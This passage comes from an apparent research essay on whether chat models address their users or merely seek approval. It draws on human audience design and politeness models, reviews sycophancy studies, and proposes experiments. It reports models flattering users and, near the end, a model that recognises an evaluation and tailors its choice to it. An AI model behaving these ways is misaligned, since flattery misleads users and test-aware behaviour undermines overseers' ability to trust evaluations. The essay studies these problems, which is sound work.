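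Studies of brain activity suggest that listeners, at least, can use some information about a speaker very quickly. When Dutch listeners heard an adult voice talk about needing a teddy bear to sleep, their brains responded within a few hundred milliseconds, much as they do to a word that makes no sense in its sentence. A German study and the averaged results of a Spanish one found only a later response to such mismatches, so the timing is uncertain. These experiments concern what sort of person is speaking, which a voice reveals at once. Working out what that person can see or knows may well take longer.

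People can address someone even when they misjudge what that person knows or sees. Someone who asks a colleague for "the small ring" when the colleague can see only one ring is still speaking to that colleague. So if a model fails to allow for what the poet knows, that is weak evidence that it is not addressing the poet. And if much human adjustment comes from habit and recent exposure, a critic who dismisses a model's adjustments because they rely on shallow cues would have to dismiss many human ones too.

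### What the comparison establishes

Both factual premises hold, provided that "often" qualifies the first as well as the second. The third premise must mean that people seek approval and address their listeners in the same remark, because the conclusion would not follow if they did so only in separate remarks. The travel assistant did both when she told a client the price of a flight, since she wanted the client to know the price and also to like her.

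One such case refutes the claim that anything that predicts a listener's reactions, or seeks approval, cannot be addressing the listener. But the case doesn't show that models address anyone, because something could do both without addressing the listener. The travel assistant also wanted her clients to understand, and whether a model has any such aim is the point in dispute.

Human speakers adjust to third parties as well as to the person in front of them. In this respect they resemble language models, whose preference training favours replies that please a grader the user never meets. Bell discusses a Hawaiian man, known as Sailor, whose English became more standard when a researcher joined a group of his friends. The average shift was 29% when the researcher was only listening and 62% when Sailor was talking to him directly. Other studies that Bell reviews also suggest that a third party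 usually has a weaker effect than the addressee.

A speaker can have another audience in mind and still be addressing the listener, as long as the listener's understanding affects what the speaker says. For example, a teacher who is being observed by an inspector may choose every example partly with the inspector in mind and still be teaching the children. But if the children were plainly lost and the teacher carried on unchanged, it would be fairer to say that the lesson was for the inspector.

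### Proposed differences between people and models

A critic might accept all this and reply that people, unlike models, sometimes give up approval for the listener's sake. A friend may tell the poet that the ending fails, knowing that the remark will spoil the evening. This is good evidence of address, because wanting the poet to know explains the remark and wanting to be liked does not. But address can't require giving up approval, since people who never risk anyone's displeasure still address others.

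Models may also be capable of addressing their listeners rather than only seeking approval. A model can criticise a hopeful poet's work, but its developers may have rewarded it for doing so, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. The same problem arises with people, because a critic who loses one poet's goodwill may gain a reputation for honesty. The best evidence, for a model or a person, would be a remark that helped the listener but that nobody whose approval mattered to the speaker would welcome.

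People also have a stake in being understood. The students arranging shapes wanted to finish quickly and without errors, so both had a reason to avoid misunderstandings. A model loses nothing if the poet cuts the wrong stanza. But human stakes vary widely. Someone who gives a tourist directions has still addressed the tourist, despite probably never learning whether the tourist arrived. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs acknowledge that people at a party may need to understand each other very little to keep a conversation going. Having a stake explains why people make an effort to be understood, so a model's lack of one is a reason to check whether it makes that effort. The lack of a stake has more bearing on whether a model can be answerable.

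People also remember whom they talked to, whereas a chat model has only the conversation record and any saved notes. Speaking can even change what people believe, as it did for the students who described Michael. But lasting memory does not seem necessary for addressing someone. A person with severe amnesia who warns a stranger about a loose step has warned that stranger, even if they forget both the stranger and the step ten minutes later. The students whose message supposedly failed had also written it for Armin, although writing it did not reliably change how they remembered Michael.

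Armin was fictional, as the listener usually is in these experiments. The students adjusted to him because they believed he existed. Adjustment is therefore evidence of how a speaker represents the listener, and doesn't depend on actual contact with the listener. A chat model does have a real listener, so the dispute is about the model as a speaker.

The last proposed difference is that people learn to adjust in live exchanges, where they immediately see a puzzled look or get a wrong response. A chat model learns first from written records of other people's exchanges and then from graders, who may not have needed the answer. This training could well leave gaps in its ability to adjust. Human partners shorten their repeated descriptions without being asked, but in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) found that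 pairs of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 models did so substantially only when told to.

Still, how a speaker learned a skill does not determine what they use it for. Someone who learned French only from novels may sound odd in a Paris bakery, but they are asking the baker for bread. Learning from live exchange makes a speaker more likely to pay attention to whether the listener understands. If a model learned to do this another way, that would not be a reason to deny that it was doing it.

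### The flatterer and the salesperson

Some human speakers lack most of what distinguishes the considerate friend. Suppose a flatterer praises the poem only to get an invitation to the poet's house. The flatterer predicts what will please the poet and says it, without caring whether it is true. This is still communication by Grice's standard, because the flatterer openly intends the poet to think that the flatterer admires the poem, and hides only the reason for saying so. In that sense the flatterer aims to be understood, though the compliment doesn't help the poet understand the poem.

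The poet may also feel wronged on discovering the flattery and hold the flatterer to account, which would make little sense if the flatterer had never been talking to the poet. A follower of Habermas would call the praise strategic, but that criticises how the flatterer treated the poet, and it applies only if the flatterer said something to the poet.

Experiments suggest that flattering a listener does little to change the speaker's own opinion. Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine describe studies in which some speakers were paid to match their listener's attitude and others were asked to entertain the listener with a caricature. Both groups slanted their descriptions more than speakers in the standard experiment did, but their memories did not shift. A flatterer may therefore appear to agree with a listener more strongly than someone whom the listener has influenced.

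Showing that a model addresses its users would not show that they can trust it. The flatterer addresses the poet, but the flatterer's praise doesn't depend on the quality of the poem, so it isn't evidence that the poem is good. If the model resembles the flatterer, the same is true of its praise, even though it addresses the poet.

Salespeople who follow a script raise a different problem, because the words are not their own. Bell discusses William Labov's study of three New York department stores, where Labov was always the customer, yet the staff's pronunciation of r varied with the social standing of each store's usual customers. Bell concludes that in such brief encounters staff speak to an ideal customer, and begin to adjust to the real one only if the conversation continues. A telephone script is even further removed from the actual listener, because someone else wrote it for a typical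 customer. The company may have kept its sentences only because they sold well, much as training keeps the kinds of reply that score well.

A seller who reads from a script can still address the customer. Suppose a customer wrongly believes that the price of a broadband contract includes television. A seller who stops to correct this wants the customer to understand the offer, even if the correction is scripted. A seller who notices the mistake but reads out the next line wants the sale, but is still talking to the customer. A seller who reads the script aloud in a language they don't know is a doubtful case. That seller can't intend the customer to understand anything in particular, so it is more natural to say that the company is addressing the customer through the seller.

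Goffman describes shop assistants who sell a customer a shoe that fits but say it is the size the customer would like to take. They can please the customer and still provide the right shoe because they know the customer's real size. A model that flatters a poet about a poem's ending and then supplies a better one would be doing something similar. Doing this skilfully would be evidence that the model had information about what was wrong with the poem, but not that it wanted the poet to know.

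Critics of the address account tend to see a chat model as the seller who doesn't know the language, while defenders of the account see it as one of the sellers who do. The comparison with people cannot decide between these views, but it does clarify what the critics have to prove. Since all these sellers may be good at pleasing customers, the critics have to show that the model lacks the understanding or the aims that even an insincere seller has.

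## A formal model of speakers who inform, please and manage impressions

The travel assistant wanted her clients to know the price of a flight and to like her. Cognitive scientists can describe such mixed motives with the Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. In this model, a speaker chooses words by predicting how a listener will interpret them. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the most prominent formal account of its kind. Later versions give each motive a weight, so researchers can estimate from someone's words how much they care about informing and how much about pleasing.

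### From literal meaning to a choice of words

Suppose someone has baked a bad cake and asks a friend how it tastes. The friend can say "terrible", "okay" or "amazing". The baker starts out thinking the cake is equally likely to be good or bad.

The calculation begins with a literal listener, who takes words at face value. For each possibility, this listener multiplies how likely it was beforehand by how well the words describe it, then scales the results to add up to 1. If a cake is equally likely to be good or bad, and "terrible" describes a bad cake 19 times as well as a good one, a literal listener who hears "terrible" will believe that the cake is bad with probability 0.95. Suppose that hearing "okay" instead would leave the probability at 0.5, and "amazing" would reduce it to 0.05.

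The next speaker knows that the cake is bad and wants the listener to know it too. The informational utility of an utterance is the natural logarithm of the probability that the listener assigns to the truth after hearing it. This utility is −0.05 for "terrible", −0.69 for "okay" and −3.00 for "amazing". The maximum is 0, which would mean that the listener was certain of the truth. The speaker chooses each utterance with a probability proportional to exp(α × utility), where α measures how reliably the speaker picks the best option. With α = 1, the speaker says "terrible" 63% of the time, "okay" 33% and "amazing" 3%. With α = 5, "terrible" rises to 96%.

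The third step adds a pragmatic listener, who infers the cake's quality from what the speaker says. On hearing "amazing", this listener compares how often the speaker would say it about a good cake and about a bad one, then applies Bayes' rule. If the speaker only wants to inform, and α is 1, the listener still concludes there is a 5% chance the cake is bad. The extra reasoning makes more difference when the speaker might be trying to be kind.

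### Weighing kindness against information

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, gave the speaker a second motive. The social utility of an utterance is how much the listener would value what it leads them to believe. If believing that the cake is good is worth 1 to the baker and believing that it is bad is worth 0, the social utilities of "terrible", "okay" and "amazing" are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. A speaker with both motives combines them:

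utility = φ × ln P(truth | words) + (1 − φ) × expected value to the listener

The number φ runs from 0, for a speaker who only wants to please, to 1, for one who only wants to inform. At φ = 0.5, the utilities of the three utterances are about −0.001, −0.097 and −1.023. With α = 1, taking the exponential of each gives 1.00, 0.91 and 0.36. Dividing these by their total, 2.27, gives the probabilities in the table's third column.

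| What the friend says about a bad cake | φ = 1 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| "Okay" | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| "Amazing" | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

Social utility does not depend on how good the cake really is. A friend with φ = 0 would therefore use the words in the last column just as often for a good cake, and the baker could learn nothing about the cake from them.

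A pragmatic listener who knows the speaker's φ can allow for the speaker's kindness. If a friend with φ = 0.5 says "amazing", there is a 21% chance that the cake is bad. If the friend's φ is 0.1, the chance is 45%, only slightly below the 50% the baker assumed beforehand. The poet deciding how much to discount a chat model's praise faces the same calculation without knowing φ.

### Wanting to seem honest or kind

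A listener who doesn't know φ has to infer it along with the quality of the cake. Suppose the baker thinks the friend's φ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. Hearing "amazing" raises the probability that φ is 0.1, the kinder value, from 50% to 56%, while hearing "terrible" lowers it to 44%. A speaker who foresees this can choose words partly for the impression they give.

Yoon and colleagues therefore added a more sophisticated speaker, who talks to the pragmatic listener and has three motives:

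utility = ω_inf × informational + ω_soc × social + ω_pres × presentational − cost

The three ω weights add up to 1, and the model penalises longer utterances. Presentational utility is the logarithm of the probability that the listener assigns to the φ the speaker wants to project. So φ now stands for the balance between informing and pleasing that the speaker wants to appear to have, while the ω weights set how much each goal actually affects the choice of words.

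A flatterer may care a great deal about seeming kind and very little about how the listener feels. Yoon and colleagues point out that someone who wants to seem informative should speak more negatively than someone who only wants to inform, because listeners can't easily attribute harsh words to kindness. A speaker who wants to seem both honest and kind can instead say something indirect, such as "not terrible".

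Presentational utility looks a little like Grice's second clause, since both concern what the listener thinks the speaker is trying to do. But Grice requires the listener to recognise an intention the speaker really has, whereas presentational utility rewards the speaker for any favourable impression, including a false one.

To test the three-motive account, Yoon and colleagues recruited 202 people in the United States. In one scenario, Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how it was. Participants saw how many hearts out of three Ann thought the poem deserved, and learned whether she wanted to give accurate feedback, make Bob feel good, or both. They then chose what she would say by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When Ann thought badly of the work and had both aims, participants more often chose negations such as "It wasn't terrible".

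The full account explained 97% of the variation in people's choices. An account with only the informational motive explained 83%, and one with only the social motive 22%. Leaving out just the social motive hardly reduced the figure, at 96%. However, a statistical comparison that penalises flexible accounts favoured the full one by at least 50,000 to 1. Only the full account reproduced people's strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad" when the poem deserved no hearts and Ann wanted to be both honest and kind. These are the weights that best fitted people's choices:

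| Ann's aim | ω_inf | ω_soc | ω_pres | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To inform | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| To be kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The presentational weight was the largest in every row, even though nobody had told the participants that Ann cared about how she came across. This supports the claim that people often consider what others will think of them when they speak. Conveying information also mattered, since the informational weight never fell below a quarter. But the participants were choosing words for Ann, so strictly the weights describe how they expect people to talk.

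### Preference training as a pragmatic speaker

Nobody designed preference training to imitate this account of human speech, but its mathematics is similar. Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, starts from a speaker who cannot consider every possible sentence. A "base speaker" proposes plausible utterances. A "theory-of-mind listener", which is the speaker's own model of the real listener, estimates how likely each one is to get the speaker's intention across. The speaker's choices then follow this rule:

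P(utterance) ∝ base speaker's probability × P(listener infers the intention | utterance)

As described earlier, the optimum of preference training multiplies the reference model's probability for a reply by exp(reward/β). Nguyen treats the reference model as the base speaker and exp(reward/β) as the listener. Training a chat model to maximise reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, is then the same as bringing its replies as close as possible to those of a speaker built from these two parts. The listener-modelling happens during training, so the finished chat model can reply without using the reward model.

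The algebra is correct, but the interpretation depends on treating a reward as the probability that a listener will infer an intention. In Nguyen's main example, a user asks for a summary of a text. The listener should infer an intention to write a concise, faithful summary, which is the task the user set, and the reward model predicts how well a reader will think the summary fulfils that intention. If the poet asks for an opinion, the equivalent intention would be to give good feedback, and the poet could recognise it without learning anything about the poem. Ann has something more specific to convey, which is how many hearts she thinks Bob's poem deserves.

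Nothing in the reward corresponds to Ann's opinion. Informational utility measures whether Bob recovers her opinion of the poem, so if she changes her mind, different words become the most informative. A reward model scores only how much a rater would like a reply, so it can give a high score even if the speaker did not set out to convey any meaning. A reward that measured only how pleasant a reply was would correspond to the social term, and nothing would correspond to the informational term.

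If graders mark down misleading praise, the score depends on the poem, and a chat model trained on such scores might behave much like an informative speaker. But the graders' opinion would still determine the reward. The formula does not cover whether the network also forms its own opinion and chooses words to convey it.

Nguyen identifies two other ways in which a reward model falls short of a listener. A real listener could take an utterance to mean many things, whereas the reward model scores only how well the utterance serves its intended purpose. A summary that scores 6 out of 10 might be too long or inaccurate, and the score doesn't show which. The reward model also predicts a rater's immediate judgment, not what people do afterwards. A recipe might appeal to a rater but turn out to be poisonous. Nguyen adds that a chat model may still have learned from human writing to consider such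 things, even though the reward model does not.

Nguyen also shows that any language model counts as a bounded pragmatic speaker if the same network fills both roles, because the utterance with the highest probability also has the highest squared probability. Even a base model that has never received a rating qualifies, so fitting this description is no evidence that a chat model addresses anyone. Nguyen separates the roles to help developers see whether a failure comes from poor suggestions, a poor model of the listener or a poor way of choosing between suggestions.

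A recent experiment shows that such failures still happen. In *CRAFT*, Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy (2026) gave three language models different partial views of a block structure and had them tell a fourth what to build. Each of the three had to work out what the builder still needed to know. Across the 15 models tested, stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to better coordination. They point out that preference training rewards replies people like but doesn't explicitly train models for this kind of communication.

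### Fitting the weights to chat models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, used the polite-speech account to measure what chat models' word choices favour. They took the scenarios from Yoon and colleagues, replaced the hearts with a scale of one to five stars, and asked each model to pick one of the same eight utterances. To find the literal meaning each model assigned to the words, they asked it in a separate task whether a speaker with a given opinion thought the cake was, for example, "not bad". They then estimated the values of φ, α and the ω weights that best explained each model's choices.

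The commercial models, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in 2024 and 2025, included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. Models that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than models that did not. That is larger than the 0.12 difference between people whose speaker wanted to inform and those whose speaker wanted to be kind. Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium made no reliable difference.

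Since φ is the balance that a speaker projects, the reasoning models chose words like a speaker who wanted to seem more informative. The weight on actually informing was also higher in Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models, but Google's showed no reliable change in any of the ω weights. Because the comparison was between different models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, other changes in training could explain part of the difference.

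Nobody appears to have published a fit of these weights for the models of late 2026. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that requiring models to reason for longer made them more likely to be honest. This finding is consistent with the higher φ, but it doesn't distinguish being informative from wanting to seem informative.

Murthy and colleagues also tracked how the weights changed during preference training, using two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each on two sets of preferences, with and without a separate reward model, and repeated the test at regular intervals. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Training on human preferences that emphasised helpfulness and harmlessness led to a higher social weight than training on AI-generated preferences that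 focused more on following instructions. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which raters who liked praise and raters who liked frankness produced different models.

The choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the preferences or the training method. Qwen, which had been trained on a large amount of synthetic mathematical text, gave more weight to informing than Llama did throughout. This is some evidence against the view that training on approval accounts for most of how a chat model talks. But the developers had already trained both models as assistants, so graders may have influenced the starting models too.

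#### A possible signature of sycophancy

Murthy and colleagues suggest that a sycophantic model would have a high presentational weight, a φ towards the kind end, and low weights on both informing the listener and making the listener feel good. This profile fits the flatterer who wants an invitation, but not a friend who tells a white lie to spare the baker's feelings, since that friend would have a high social weight.

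Murthy and colleagues found no strong example of this pattern in the models they tested, and they propose trying the method on models already known to be sycophantic. Without that check, it is hard to tell whether the tested models were not sycophantic or the pattern misses the kinds of sycophancy that chat models show, which other researchers have tested more directly. The scenarios also state what the speaker thinks of the cake, whereas a user hoping for praise usually gives the model only the work and some sign of that hope.

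### When the choice of words is free

*Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) compared people and chat models on the same scenarios without fitting the weights. When choosing among the eight fixed utterances, most models with about 70 billion parameters or more followed the human pattern fairly well, including the use of "wasn't terrible" for poor work. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's choices had a correlation of 0.83 with people's. The smallest models, with 8 billion parameters, showed essentially no correlation.

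The models had some of this ability before they were trained as assistants. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B reached a correlation of 0.71, and the assistant version reached 0.78. For Llama-3.1-70B, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.76. Base models can therefore learn a good deal about how people balance honesty and kindness just by predicting what people write, and later training strengthens or adjusts what they learned.

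When Zhao and Hawkins gave the models no goal, most answered much as they did when told to be both informative and kind. GPT-4o was an exception. Its default answers had a correlation of 0.99 with those it gave when told to be informative, and 0.31 with those it gave when told to be kind. If approval training had taught these models only to please, their default answers should have been closest to the kind ones, but none of the larger models showed this pattern. Zhao and Hawkins nevertheless conclude that it is difficult to say which goals the models were pursuing.

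With fixed choices, people's answers were spread over several utterances, while a model usually gave the same one every time for a given situation. Models were also sensitive to small changes in the task. Replacing a five-point rating scale with a four-point one lowered the correlation for Llama-3.1-70B from 0.69 to 0.59, while people's answers remained stable. A weight that depends on the rating scale probably doesn't reflect a settled aim.

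In a second experiment, 156 people and three chat models wrote their own replies. Other people then compared a person's reply with a model's and preferred the model's in 66% of cases. The models often paid a compliment and followed it with a suggestion, which none of the eight fixed utterances allows. Zhao and Hawkins acknowledge that the judges may simply have liked longer or more formal replies.

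In a comparison that better shows what the replies conveyed, judges saw the speaker's true rating and chose between a reply written for that rating and one written for a different rating. They picked the matching reply about 76% of the time when models had written both, and about 71% when people had. A speaker who only wanted to please would have said the same thing whatever the rating, so the models' replies, however polite, conveyed information about the speaker's opinion.

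### Why a weight is not yet a goal

In both studies, the prompt supplied the opinion. The chat models did not have to judge a cake or a poem before deciding how to talk about it, so the results don't show whether a model that rates a poem's last stanza poorly will choose words that let the poet know.

It is also unclear whose speech the weights describe. Murthy and colleagues asked their question in three ways: what a named speaker would say, what the user should say, and what the model itself would say. They then averaged the results. Only the last version is about the model's own speech. The other two could measure how well the model predicts or advises a person, which it could do accurately without sharing that person's aims.

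The estimated weight of one motive depends on which others the researcher includes. When Yoon and colleagues left out self-presentation, they estimated a social weight of 0.46 for people with both aims. When they included it, their estimate from the same choices fell to 0.11. Much of what had looked like concern for Bob's feelings now looked like concern for Ann's image. The statistical comparison is a reason to prefer the second analysis for people, but the same three motives may not suit chat models. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might describe the models better, and that the more complex version of the account may not give stable estimates.

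Even a perfect fit would show only that the choices match those of a speaker with certain goals. A program that looked up what people usually say about one-star cakes would get much the same weights as the people it copied. Human speakers partly rely on custom too, and *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* models polite speech as a mixture of working out what will succeed and following what a community usually says. A weight fitted to a person's words can therefore reflect habit as well as a present wish to inform or please.

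The formula implies a difference between a goal and a habit. Each ω weight multiplies a prediction about one listener, so a change in that prediction should change what the speaker says. Suppose the baker mentions that they have always taken "not terrible" as high praise. A friend who wants the baker to know that the cake is bad will need to say something else, while a friend who is only following custom will still say "not terrible".

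## Which observations could separate the accounts

Experimenters can test a chat model by changing one thing that might guide its reply, holding the others fixed, and seeing whether the reply changes.

Four hypotheses about a trained model's replies need separating:

1. Understanding: the replies depend on what this listener needs in order to understand.
2. User approval: they depend on what this user would like to read.
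3. Grader approval: they depend on what the model takes its grader to reward.
4. Usual reply: they depend only on what usually follows in such dialogues.

More than one of these accounts could be partly true of the same model, just as a speaker can try partly to inform and partly to please.

Ordinary conversation fits all four accounts. Suppose a poet asks what a villanelle is and gets a clear explanation. The poet understands and likes it, a rater would mark it highly, and clear explanations usually follow such questions. But a conversation can go well without the listener understanding much. In *DischargeBench*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) had chat models explain hospital discharge instructions to patients simulated by another model. A judging model gave every OpenAI model at least 4.87 out of 5 for responsiveness, clarity and clinical relevance. When the patients answered questions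 about their diagnosis and treatment, the best average score was 0.72 out of 1. Some patients were designed to have poor health literacy, so a perfect score may have been impossible.

### Five tests and what each hypothesis predicts

The last column shows which requirement for address each test concerns: (a) fitting the reply to the listener, (b) aiming at the listener's understanding, (c) intending the listener to recognise that aim, or (d) being answerable to the listener.

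| Test | Understanding | User approval | Grader approval | Usual reply | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change what the listener knows, but not what would please | Explanation changes to suit | No change | Changes only if the model thinks graders reward fit | Changes only after familiar cues | (a) |
| Change what the grader rewards, but not the listener | No change | No change | Reply changes to suit the grader | No change | (b) |
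| Edit the model's internal information about the listener | Reply follows edits to what the listener knows | Reply follows edits to what the listener likes | Reply follows edits only if the model thinks graders reward fit | Reply shifts to what such users usually get | (a) |
| Compare the model before and after preference training | It still checks and corrects where raters don't reward this | Replies please users more | Replies begin to vary with beliefs about graders | Only tone and format change | None directly |
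| Present a listener who is satisfied but has misunderstood | It corrects the error | It corrects only users who welcome it | It corrects only if it thinks graders will care | A friendly goodbye | (b), partly (c) |

For the first test, an experimenter could invent two users who both want a short, friendly answer but know different things. Real readers of both kinds would first rate possible replies, and the experimenter would keep only the topics on which both groups preferred the same replies. The difference in knowledge should also be unusual. Simple explanations often follow "I'm a beginner", so giving one would fit the usual-reply hypothesis too. A more telling test would use a poet who knows what a villanelle is but thinks its repeated lines can go anywhere, and check whether the model explains only where they go.

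The experimenter should also run each conversation without the user's remark about what they know, because a model might give a suitable explanation by luck or habit. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, where models could often identify what a speaker had implied without seeing the speaker's words or their context.

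Højmark and colleagues have developed a method for the second test. They train two copies of a model on invented documents, such as articles and memos, that make opposite claims about what graders reward, then give both copies the same task. Telling a model only about graders did not work well, because it tended to infer that other people wanted the same thing. The documents therefore also state that users, or the company's leaders, want the opposite. To check the method, they trained three models to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. In the poet's case, one copy could be taught that graders reward frank criticism and users prefer encouragement, and the other copy the reverse.

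The third test changes the model's internal information about the person it is talking to, called its user model. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, compress this information into 128 numbers, which they can read, alter and write back without changing the prompt. In their example, lowering the user's inferred income makes a model recommend cheaper travel. An experimenter could separately alter the model's estimates of what the poet knows and what the poet likes, and see which edit changes the explanation.

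Such edits are not yet precise enough to settle the question. In one model, Holmov and colleagues' edits changed the intended belief about the user 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size. But they also changed the model's other beliefs about the user 37% of the time on average. An edit to the model's belief about what the poet knows might therefore also change its belief about what the poet would enjoy, so the experimenter would have to measure both.

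Other stages of training besides preference training can also teach a model to please, which complicates the fourth test. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that three open models were on average about as sycophantic after training on example dialogues as in their final form. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), by contrast, gives a mathematical account of how preference training can make sycophancy worse, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier findings about base models conflict.

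The answer may depend on the behaviour. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which base models rarely gave up a correct answer just because someone challenged it, while later versions did so more often. A good comparison would therefore cover several training stages and behaviours, including the follow-up and clarification questions that *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) counted. Models already shaped by graders may have written the example dialogues, which would complicate the comparison. Even a clear result would show where a behaviour came from but not what the model now uses it for.

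### A listener who is satisfied but has misunderstood

Egenberg, Lie and colleagues (2025), in *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients*, report a doctor's story about a man with diabetes. The doctor asked him to add metformin to the medicine he was already taking. Three months later he said the new medicine was fine, but his blood sugar had not improved. He had thought he was supposed to stop taking the old one.

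*Understanding Is a Process* distinguishes misunderstanding, in which the listener is not immediately aware of any problem, from non-understanding, in which the listener is aware of it and usually does something about it. Answering a listener who asks "What do you mean?" doesn't help separate the accounts, because the answer would also please the listener. When a listener is wrong but contented, the speaker's only reason to say more is that the listener is wrong.

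Suppose the poet asks about sending a poem to three magazines at once. The model replies that the magazines allow this if the poet tells the others as soon as one accepts the poem. The poet thanks the model warmly and says, "So I tell the others once one of them publishes it." Months can pass between acceptance and publication, and a second magazine might accept the poem in the meantime. In the control condition, the poet is just as grateful but says "accepts" instead of "publishes".

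An experimenter would need many such cases, say 100 pieces of advice on different subjects, each with a correct and an incorrect restatement. The experimenter would write the advice into the conversation record instead of letting the model compose it, so that the advice is identical in both versions. People who grade chat replies, with no warning about errors, would then compare a friendly goodbye with a correction. The experimenter would keep only the cases in which most graders missed the error and preferred the goodbye.

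Besides the restatement, three other things would vary:

- The user has said either that they like having details checked or that they hate being corrected.
- One copy of the model has learned that graders reward catching such errors and users would rather not hear about them, and another copy has learned the reverse.
- The conversation takes place either on a helpline where advisers routinely confirm details or in a casual chat.

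The design has 16 conditions, so 100 pieces of advice would give 1,600 conversations. A base model would continue the same conversations to estimate what usually follows. This estimate should come before the results, because otherwise a defender of the usual-reply hypothesis could call any result usual.

The main measure is how often the model corrects a wrong restatement, minus how often it "corrects" a right one. A model that corrected 70% of wrong restatements and 60% of right ones would score only 10 points, because it mostly adds clarifications whether or not anyone needs them.

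A model might also let an error pass because it doesn't recognise it. The experimenter should therefore ask the model in a separate conversation whether the restatement matches the advice, and count only the errors it identifies there. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) made a similar comparison. It asked models directly whether a statement was true, then put the same statement into a request for study materials, where several models objected to false statements less often. It also tried a method from *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026), which makes the reply begin with "Wait a minute". This could make models object more often, so some of their failures to object were not due to ignorance.

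A correction also has to change what the listener believes. In an experiment with 300 people, *Pushback in a Haystack* found that explicit refutations reliably changed the beliefs of English and German speakers but hints did not, while Chinese speakers showed a different pattern. The experimenter should therefore ask people to read the model's reply as if they were the poet and say when they would write to the other magazines. "Remember to keep everyone informed" would probably fail this test.

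| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Understanding | The model identifies the errors when asked, but corrects wrong restatements hardly more often than right ones, or does so only for certain users, graders or settings |
| User approval | It corrects users who hate correction as often as users who like it |
| Grader approval | Both copies correct equally often, although both can report what they learned about graders |
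| Usual reply | It corrects equally often in both settings, and far more often than the base model does |

Mixed results are likely. Suppose a model corrects 80% of wrong restatements by users who like correction and 35% by users who hate it. Suppose it also "corrects" 5% of right restatements in both groups, and that graders and settings don't change these rates. User approval then makes a large difference, but the model still corrects many users who would rather it didn't. The understanding hypothesis explains those corrections better than the other three hypotheses do.

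In a harder version, the poet would plan to do the right thing for the wrong reason, such as telling the other magazines about an acceptance in the hope that they will compete for the poem. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) addresses the same problem in mathematics teaching, where a student can reach the right answer through a misconception. A model that optimised only for the outcome could leave the poet's reason uncorrected, while one that optimised for the poet's understanding would correct it.

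### Why people have to take the test too

People also miss a great deal in conversation, so letting half the errors pass would not by itself show that a model is indifferent to its users. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) had pairs of students discuss a cartoon by typed message. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the software secretly connected them to people discussing a different cartoon. Between 27% and 42% of the students, depending on the analysis, did not notice. Galantucci and Roberts add that people often avoid correcting misunderstandings because doing so can have negative social consequences.

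Professionals can also be careless about checking that they are understood. Doctors can check a patient's understanding with teach-back, in which the patient explains the plan in their own words. In *Perception Versus Reality*, Feinberg, Ogrodnick and colleagues (2019) recorded 80 visits to trainee doctors and heard teach-back in two, though the doctors believed they used it 60% of the time. But *Working with Troubles and Failures in Conversation between Humans and Robots* cites evidence that someone says "huh?" or the equivalent about every 84 seconds in conversation. People therefore often repair misunderstandings when a listener signals a problem, but may do so much less when the listener seems happy.

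The experiment therefore needs a group of people who take the adviser's role in the same conversations and also take the separate test of whether they can spot the errors. Some would hear that a supervisor scores them on friendliness, and others that the supervisor scores accuracy. If these people corrected 55% of the errors they could spot, and fewer when the user hated correction, a model with the same pattern would, by this measure, address users no worse than people do. If people corrected nearly all of these errors, regardless of how the user felt about correction or what the supervisor scored, the model's failures would count more heavily against it.

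### The limits of behavioural tests

If graders reward real concern for understanding, the understanding and grader-approval hypotheses predict the same conduct, such as correcting the poet, so no number of ordinary conversations could separate them. Højmark and colleagues' method avoids this problem by changing what the model believes about graders, but it does so through further training, which may change other things too. A model that aimed at users' long-run approval would also behave much like one that aimed at understanding, because a poet who dislikes correction today may be grateful when the second magazine writes.

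A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues found GPT-5.5 treating a conflict between a grader's and a user's wishes as a test, and choosing the user's preferred code style for that reason. Descriptions of teach-back and of experiments like this one will probably be in later models' training text, and those models could learn to treat a grateful user with a slightly wrong summary as a test. Placing new cases within long, ordinary tasks would make recognition less likely but could not rule it out.

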